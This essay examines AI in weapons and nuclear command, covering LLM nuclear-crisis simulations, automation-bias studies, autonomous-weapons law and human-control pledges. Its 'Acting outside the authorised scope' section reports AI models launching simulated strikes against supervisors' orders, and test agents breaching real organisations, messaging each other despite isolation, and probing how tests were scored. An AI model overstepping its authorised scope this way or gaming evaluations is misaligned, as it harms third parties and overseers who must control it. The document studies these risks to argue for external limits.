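People respond to bad incentives as well. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by body counts, which gave units a reason to report dead civilians as enemy fighters. But a soldier usually knows what the commander really wants, and may feel ashamed of inflating the count.

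Someone has to choose the numbers that define the vehicle's objective. Suppose training gives the model one point for hitting a fighter and subtracts *c* points for hitting a civilian. If the model estimates a probability *p* that a person is a fighter, firing earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. A model that maximises its score fires whenever this average is positive, which happens when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 9, it fires at anyone it estimates is more than 90% likely to be a fighter, and with *c* = 99, the threshold is 99%.

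Suppose the people who score the training exercises notice only half the civilian deaths. Training then works as if *c* were 4.5 instead of 9, and the threshold falls from 90% to about 82%. The model would shoot at targets that were less likely to be valid, although nobody had decided to accept that.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do with an objective that leaves out civilians. Nine models each advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round game for control of a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none. The prompt told the model that the leadership expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. In one scenario, Alpha already held 55% of the resource and its opponent held 10%, so Alpha would win without launching a nuclear weapon.

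Each model faced that scenario 30 times in English. Five of the nine models launched in 79% to 100% of the runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that scenario, but it launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing and had no other way to win.

Language also affected Sonnet's launch rate, which fell from 40% to zero when the same prompt was in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, up from 40% without that instruction, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. None of these changes altered the military situation, so a tester who used only one wording could have concluded that the model never launches or that it nearly always does.

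Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Launching is a sensible move in a game with no victims, so the launch rates don't predict what a model would do with real weapons. They show that designers can't count on a model to consider civilians when its instructions don't tell it to.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

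*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer crises, in which both sides could fight back. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake.

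In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes. Threatening or using nuclear weapons usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Eight of the available options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

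All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Those two cases illustrate that a controller's restraint achieves little if the rest of the control link can turn a limited order into an unlimited one.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model, so a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it too cautious. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

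*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a different design, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

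Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

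Part of the gap between "under 2%" and "95%" arises because Jensen's study counts single recommendations and Payne's counts whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in almost half of the games (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%). The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models and the situations. Payne's players had a game to win and an opponent who was escalating, while Jensen's models gave one recommendation and never saw its consequences.

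GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes the effect of the set-up easier to see.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a crisis that ends on a known turn | All games |
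| Touchent | Make the last move when a launch guarantees victory | 93% to 100% of runs |

How often GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons depends on the situation. A model may also give different answers to the same question. In Jensen's study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of the prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

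If a developer says that its model never escalates to nuclear use, one simulated game in which it does refutes the claim. But good results in simulations can't establish that the model would never use nuclear weapons in real command, however many games the developer runs. Real leaders get contradictory reports, consult other people, talk to the enemy privately and can put off a decision. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and Jensen's multiple-choice questions left out private signalling and requests for more information.

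Neither study gave people the same task, so neither shows whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would be. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China conflict scenario with no nuclear options. But no government publicly proposes to let a language model decide on a launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Models may still influence the advice people use to make it.

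### Acting outside the authorised scope

An AI with a sensible objective may still use means that nobody authorised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models in simulated settings. Some models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning abilities didn't remove the risk.

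In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, also crossed limits outside simulations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which also makes the case an example of a badly pursued objective.

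On 30 July Anthropic, the company behind Claude, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how often AI models attack targets outside their assigned scope without being asked to. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The entire test was simulated, including the targets.

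These were software agents on computer networks, and their testers had given them hacking tasks, so the figures don't show how often an armed vehicle would disobey. Two lessons still apply to weapons. An instruction to stay within certain limits doesn't stop a model from crossing them, so a weapon needs limits that hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Testers can also be wrong about whether a test is sealed off from the outside world, which matters a great deal on a range with live ammunition.

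The more the model can do, the more the incidents should worry the vehicle's designer. A model that can only output "fire" or "hold" can shoot the wrong person, but it can't contact other vehicles or change its own settings. A language-model agent that plans the mission, drives, and exchanges messages with headquarters has many more ways to exceed its orders. A designer can avoid much of this risk by using a controller that can do only what the job requires.

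Humans who control weapons also overstep their authority. An air controller told the American F-16 pilot near Kandahar to hold fire, but he claimed self-defence and bombed the Canadian soldiers anyway. Armies deal with this through training, supervision and punishment, and a soldier who disobeys usually does so alone.

### The same error in every copy

Vehicles running the same model all have the same blind spots, whereas soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and temper. These shared blind spots can make a large difference even when the vehicles' average error rate is no worse than the soldiers'.

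Suppose 100 vehicles each come across a wedding party firing into the air. If a different soldier controls each vehicle and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking the party for an attack, about five vehicles will open fire. Now suppose one model controls them all, with a 5% chance that its training left it unable to recognise such parties. The average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no vehicle fires and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

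The second pattern is harder to manage. Commanders can warn other soldiers after one makes a mistake, but they have no time to do so when 100 copies of an AI make the same mistake within an hour. A few days of trouble-free use are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because the fleet may not yet have encountered a scene that all its vehicles would misread.

In practice, copies don't behave identically. In Jensen's study, one language model gave different answers to the same question on different runs, and about 500 of the agents in the Hugging Face case did not join the attack. An image classifier's output may also change with the camera angle. A real fleet's behavior therefore lies somewhere between the two patterns, and testers should measure where by showing many copies slightly different views of the same scene.

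Soldiers can also share errors, for example if they all receive a mistaken intelligence report that the enemy uses white vans. Brain-controlled vehicles would share their decoder's software, although each decoder is fitted to one person. One advantage of copies is that engineers who find an error can correct it in all of them at once. They then have to test the new version, because training the model to recognise weddings, for example, may make it worse at something else. An adversary who finds or plants a flaw can also exploit it in every vehicle.

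### Whether a tested machine could do better than a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't get frightened, angry or tired, has no friends to avenge, and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of the soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

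These are real advantages over a soldier on a street corner. But a soldier who controls the example vehicle remotely isn't in danger either, and so can also wait and risk losing the vehicle. The absence of fear is therefore mostly an argument for remote control. The AI still has the advantage that it doesn't get tired, and possibly that it doesn't get angry, since a remote soldier may have lost friends in the same battle.

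Arkin's argument is about what robots could do, and only testing could show whether a particular robot does it. Testers would have to show soldiers and the AI the same scenes through the same camera, and give both the same chance to wait for a better view. Comparing the AI with people who must react to a rapid stream of images would be unfair to the people. Testers should report missed fighters and shots at civilians separately, because a single accuracy figure would be as useless here as it is for a brain link.

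It is fairly easy to detect a difference between the average error rates of soldiers and an AI. If soldiers wrongly fire at 5% of civilians and the AI at 2.5%, testing each on about 900 scenes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. But an average can hide a group that the AI treats much worse. For example, the AI might wrongly fire at 1% of ordinary civilians and 40% of civilians carrying long tools, while soldiers err 5% of the time with both.

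| Place | Civilians with long tools, out of 1,000 met | Wrongful shots by soldiers | Wrongful shots by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 50 | 50 | About 30 |
| Farmland at harvest | 500 | 50 | 205 |

In the town the AI makes fewer errors than the soldiers, although it is eight times as dangerous as they are to anyone carrying a hoe. In the fields it makes about four times as many errors as the soldiers. Testers who used only town scenes would have recommended the same model for both places. An army could still lawfully use such an AI in towns if it knew about the weakness and could keep the vehicle out of farmland.

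Testers need far larger tests to show that an error is rare. By the rule of three, showing that the AI wrongly fires at fewer than one in 10,000 civilians takes about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful shot. The encounters also have to differ from one another, since 30,000 frames from one street mostly test the AI on that street. The test should include people trying to fool the AI, as the Marines did, because an enemy will also try to fool it.

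If an AI passed all this, it would be hard to defend using a soldier who kills more civilians than the AI would. The remaining objections would be those that don't depend on error rates, such as Noll's view that only a person can apply the law and Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for each death. For now, unreliability is reason enough to oppose an AI weapon that selects people as targets, but it is a much weaker objection to one that shoots only at missiles.

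### The rules on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others, but no treaty deals with them specifically. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

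The parties' review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

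Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. It also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, since 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument the month before. Both reactions are partly right, because the parties have moved from discussing an instrument to drafting one, but the states most able to build these weapons have accepted no limits.

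The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover the AI vehicle unless a person selected each target. A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles could remain legal, with restrictions.

American policy is less strict. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous weapons and sets out how to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot, and an official quoted by Breaking Defense said it "does not prohibit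 the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

Under the directive's definitions, the vehicle is semi-autonomous if it fires only at targets that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if it selects targets itself, even if a supervisor can stop it. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, people routinely confuse these categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition. A buyer should therefore ask what the operator does before each shot, whatever the vehicle is called.

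The directive is also due to change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced.

Changes to American military doctrine point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026. The guidance foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors (on the loop). It also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI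 does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This statement about present practice need not contradict the guidance, which is about the future.

The Pentagon and Anthropic have disputed whether an AI's maker may restrict its military use. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* traces the dispute to negotiations over a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon rejected limits set by a private contractor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

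The courts have since disagreed about the designation, which the government based on two separate rules. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked it under one rule as "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold it under the other. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

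Neither ruling, as reported, decided whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for that, which fits the evidence from simulations and tests, though the company also has an interest in how courts and customers see it. The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. That is a fair concern about any safeguard inside a model, because the supplier controls it and the commander may not know when it will apply. It is a reason to put the limits on firing outside the model, where the armed forces can inspect and test them, but it doesn't justify removing them.

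## Judging a human decision made on an AI's advice

The most familiar limit outside the model is a requirement that a person approve its recommendations. How much control this adds depends on what the AI has done before the person is asked to approve.

Suppose a supervisor must approve every shot by the AI version of the example vehicle. The model picks one man out of thirty people on a street, zooms in on him, labels him "armed, 94%" and offers two buttons, "approve" and "reject", with a ten-second countdown. The supervisor gives the order, but the model chose whom to show, and the close-up leaves out the children standing two metres to the man's left. There is no button for waiting or looking from another side, and the countdown limits the time to decide. If the model overlooks a real attacker, the supervisor gets no request to approve or reject.

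A large number of recommendations can also reduce the time available to review each one. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. One person reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour day would have under ten minutes for each, compared with more than three days in the slower process. Shereshevsky worries more that even lawful attacks will multiply. The law permits but doesn't require armies to attack military targets, and in the past they often held back because they couldn't find or strike them all.

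*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The software doesn't determine whether an army uses the saved labor to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

### What AI could do in nuclear command and control

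Human decisions are hardest to make well in nuclear command and control, because the information comes through many systems and the time may be very short. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he still considers indirect use almost certain, because so many ordinary military systems feed into nuclear command and control. The possibilities below therefore mostly concern what AI could do.

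In missile warning systems, satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radars can confirm the missile later. AI could count the missiles, estimate where they will land, and filter out signals it classifies as false, which would then never reach a human.

AI could advise commanders by drafting response options, estimating casualties and predicting how the enemy will react. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders under pressure will get a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. The models in Payne's simulated crises never chose a concession, so a list written by one of them might not include one.

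In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, after a short conference with advisers. An AI can influence that decision without having a formal role in it. An on-screen line such as "four minutes left to respond" could affect the decision more than any recommendation. An AI could also make the decision itself, as in the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

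When a launch order is being transmitted, AI could route it around damaged lines and detect jamming. Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership, automated part of the transmission without modern AI. A fault at this stage could delay an order to stop as easily as an order to launch.

At the release stage, crews check that the order is genuine and launch the missiles. AI could monitor the equipment, update flight plans or replace the crew. Replacing the crew would remove the last people able to refuse the order. Although crews can recognise a forged or garbled order, they know too little about the crisis to recognise a mistaken one, so they are poorly placed to refuse it.

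Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, say that after the president decides to launch, land-based missiles can be fired in as little as five minutes and submarine missiles in 15. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. To launch land-based missiles before the enemy's arrive, the president therefore has roughly 25 minutes for warning, advice and decision, and far less if an enemy submarine fires from nearby.

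### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The alert carried a "high reliability" label. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

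Favaro and Schwarz say Petrov followed his gut feeling, but in later interviews he also gave reasons. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The alert contained none of this. The case shows that a warning system can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, and that a person with other information and a few minutes to think can stop the error from being passed on.

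Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Favaro and Schwarz write that reporting the apparent strike would have resulted in a Soviet nuclear attack, but Petrov could only pass on a warning. His superiors would have had to believe it, and the country's leaders would have had to order the launch.

The case also doesn't show that people are good at recognising false alarms. False alarms are far more common than attacks, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right, like the decoder that always answers "hold". But that officer would miss any real attack. Petrov's reasons suggest that he did better than this, but one correct answer can't prove that he did. Software that compared the satellite alert with the radars might also have rejected the alert.

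People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. An argument for human control that cites Petrov must also account for this case.

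### Connecting the people to the system

Favaro and Schwarz ask what would change if the people in the nuclear chain used brain–computer interfaces. Their three scenarios are thought experiments.

In one scenario, the president sends data straight to the brains of military advisers, and the senior commander is connected to an AI that calculates possible outcomes and recommends a response in real time. The commander would have more information but no guarantee that it was accurate. Favaro and Schwarz fear that the other advisers would become superfluous and that there would be less time to calm the crisis. Sending data this way would probably save little time, because the advisers would still have to think about it. A 300-word briefing takes about two minutes to hear and little more than one to read, so a printed page already provides much of the benefit.

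In another scenario, launch crews receive and carry out the order over a shared network. This would shorten a process that can already take only five minutes, and it would speed up mistaken orders as much as correct ones. It is hard to see what a state would gain from this. A state that fears losing its missiles before it can launch them could protect them by hiding them or putting them on submarines, without making the launch faster.

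In the remaining scenario, an interface sends the alert directly to the brains of Petrov and his colleagues. Petrov might not have had time to question it, or been able to tell the system's conclusion from his own. This is the most disturbing of the three scenarios and the furthest from existing technology, since Jolivet calls writing information to the brain a distant prospect. But a designer could cause much of the same harm with an ordinary screen that showed five incoming missiles and hid the fact that the radars had detected nothing.

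Favaro and Schwarz also describe how sensors could make accidents less likely. Nuclear duty is isolated and monotonous, and missile crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, poor balance, slowed movements and lapses in vigilance. Sensors that detect these signs could prompt a commander to give someone a break.

This is a better idea than any of the three scenarios because the sensor needs no connection to the weapon, and a wristband or eye tracker may be enough. It needs a rule for false alarms, because nearly everyone will have a racing heart in a real crisis, and a monitor that removed every stressed officer might have removed Petrov. A commander could use the readings to plan rest during routine duty and as a reason to add a second officer in a crisis.

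### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. Experiments have found both, and the results depend heavily on whether people can check the advice themselves.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), it was almost impossible for participants to check the AI's advice. The 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot that had told them it could be wrong gave its opinion, which was random, and the participants decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them,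 they reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about killing. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

The participants were unsure from the start, and those who yielded to the adviser had been less confident than those who did not. Asking for a second opinion is reasonable when unsure, but they gave too much weight to an adviser whose accuracy they had never seen. A warning officer with a new AI system could easily make the same mistake.

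In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst.

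People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for those least familiar with AI and 22% for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, participants got only about 53% of the aircraft right, so many were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

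In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had undergone extensive testing.

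Training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT appeared in between. Cadets also differ from civilians in ways the adjustment may not capture. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analyzed. This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the task involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, but the number should have been much smaller if it included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the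 cadet.

An Australian experiment, reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, comes closer to the situation of the example vehicle's supervisor. In it, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners at a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers with a gun or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The trainees could see the scene themselves, and the researchers had told them that labels might be wrong. The result suggests that a clear view and a plain warning help, although an experiment with 81 people could have missed a modest effect.

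*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest of these military experiments. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same research, says participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

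That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always rubber-stamp an AI's targets. But a lower approval rate doesn't show that they reject the mistaken ones. Someone who rejects one AI recommendation in five at random is also averse to algorithms, but catches only a fifth of the errors. For the same reason, an explanation that raises approval helps only if the extra approvals are correct.

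People may also follow advice on questions that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if the order of the advice matters this much, whoever programs a president's adviser has considerable influence, even if the president is free to ignore the advice.

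### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised human control, but in different words. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The most important difference is whether a statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also the work that informs that decision.

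| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Information, decision and execution |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Information, decision and execution |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over "employment decisions", and endorsed a 2024 text with the broader British and French wording | The decision in its own statement, all three in the joint text |
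| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States), and human control of all relevant weapons systems (2025) | The decision and the weapons, with no mention of advice |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) | Unclear |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" remain under human control (2026) | Decisions |

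Under the Indian wording, an AI could analyse the warning data, write the options and recommend one, as long as a person decided. The British and French wording is stricter, but its effect depends on what counts as an action "critical to informing" a decision. Filtering satellite signals should surely count. It is less clear whether using a language model to summarise intelligence reports a month before the crisis should.

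The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 version omits those words and promises one "in all cases". A lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the warning process now satisfies the commitment, though nothing suggests that the government intended this.

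The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" covers an operator who selects and authorises specific targets, but it doesn't specify what a person must do to be in the loop when an AI supplies information. An officer who glances at an AI's summary and forwards it might qualify. The major nuclear powers also have no way to check one another's promises and, according to the Association, aren't discussing how to enforce them.

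### Whether to limit AI in warning and advice

Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, says that promising to keep a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. He wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants regular reports and independent audits of the AI tools they use, and an end to plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Ending those plans would help human judgement most, because a leader who doesn't have to launch within minutes has time to ask where a warning came from.

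Kimball says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence of an intention to do this directly, and the Association's own overview says only that the integration may include these systems. The situation may have changed, or Kimball may be counting decision-support tools that sit outside these systems. US Strategic Command plans to use AI for advice rather than automated launch. Shanahan quotes its head, who said in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", subject to human authority.

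Shanahan worries most about influence that leaders don't notice. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many more sensors and networks feed into them. A president might read an intelligence assessment without knowing that a language model had drafted part of it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and without it nobody can know whether the broader pledges are being kept.

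Supporters of using AI in early warning argue that better information gives leaders more time. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and help verify arms-control agreements, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if it greatly speeds up decisions or reduces human involvement. Suppose checking an alert takes ten of the 25 minutes before a president must decide. If AI cuts the check to four minutes, the president has 21 minutes left instead of 15. But the benefit disappears if planners respond by setting an earlier deadline, or if the AI reports its conclusion so confidently that everyone thinks they don't need the extra minutes.

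Another reply is that governments won't delegate the launch decision, since leaders have an obvious interest in keeping this power. That is reassuring about who decides to launch, but it doesn't address the influence of AI advice on that decision. Payne expects AI to move towards selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating in crises.

A reasonable compromise would let AI look for reasons to doubt an alarm, such as radars that detect nothing or sunlight at a misleading angle, but would let no alarm reach the president on an AI's judgement alone. Wrongly doubting a real attack would delay the response by minutes, and a country with hidden submarines could still retaliate, whereas confirming a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The compromise is less attractive to a state whose forces might not survive a first strike, which is another reason to make those forces harder to destroy.

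### Questions for an assessor

An assessor has to check what the human can see besides the AI's output. The vehicle's supervisor should be able to see the whole street, and the warning officer should see the raw satellite and radar data. The assessor also has to trace where each source comes from. If the same model processed the satellite and radar data, a single error could affect both, and the officer would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

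The assessor should measure how long people take to check a recommendation properly and compare this with the time they have in actual use. If a proper check takes 40 seconds and the countdown lasts ten, people are approving recommendations they haven't had time to check. The assessor should also find out what happens when the countdown ends. If the system fires unless someone objects, the human is "on the loop", even if the maker describes them as "in the loop".

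Testers need to know which recommendations a supervisor refuses, as well as how many. Suppose two supervisors each review 400 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each refuses 20. One refuses 18 wrong ones and two correct ones, while the other refuses one wrong one and 19 correct ones. To tell them apart, testers have to plant errors and count the refusals of wrong and correct recommendations separately. They should plant the errors rarely, after long runs of good advice, because Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate. A supervisor who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 14% of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

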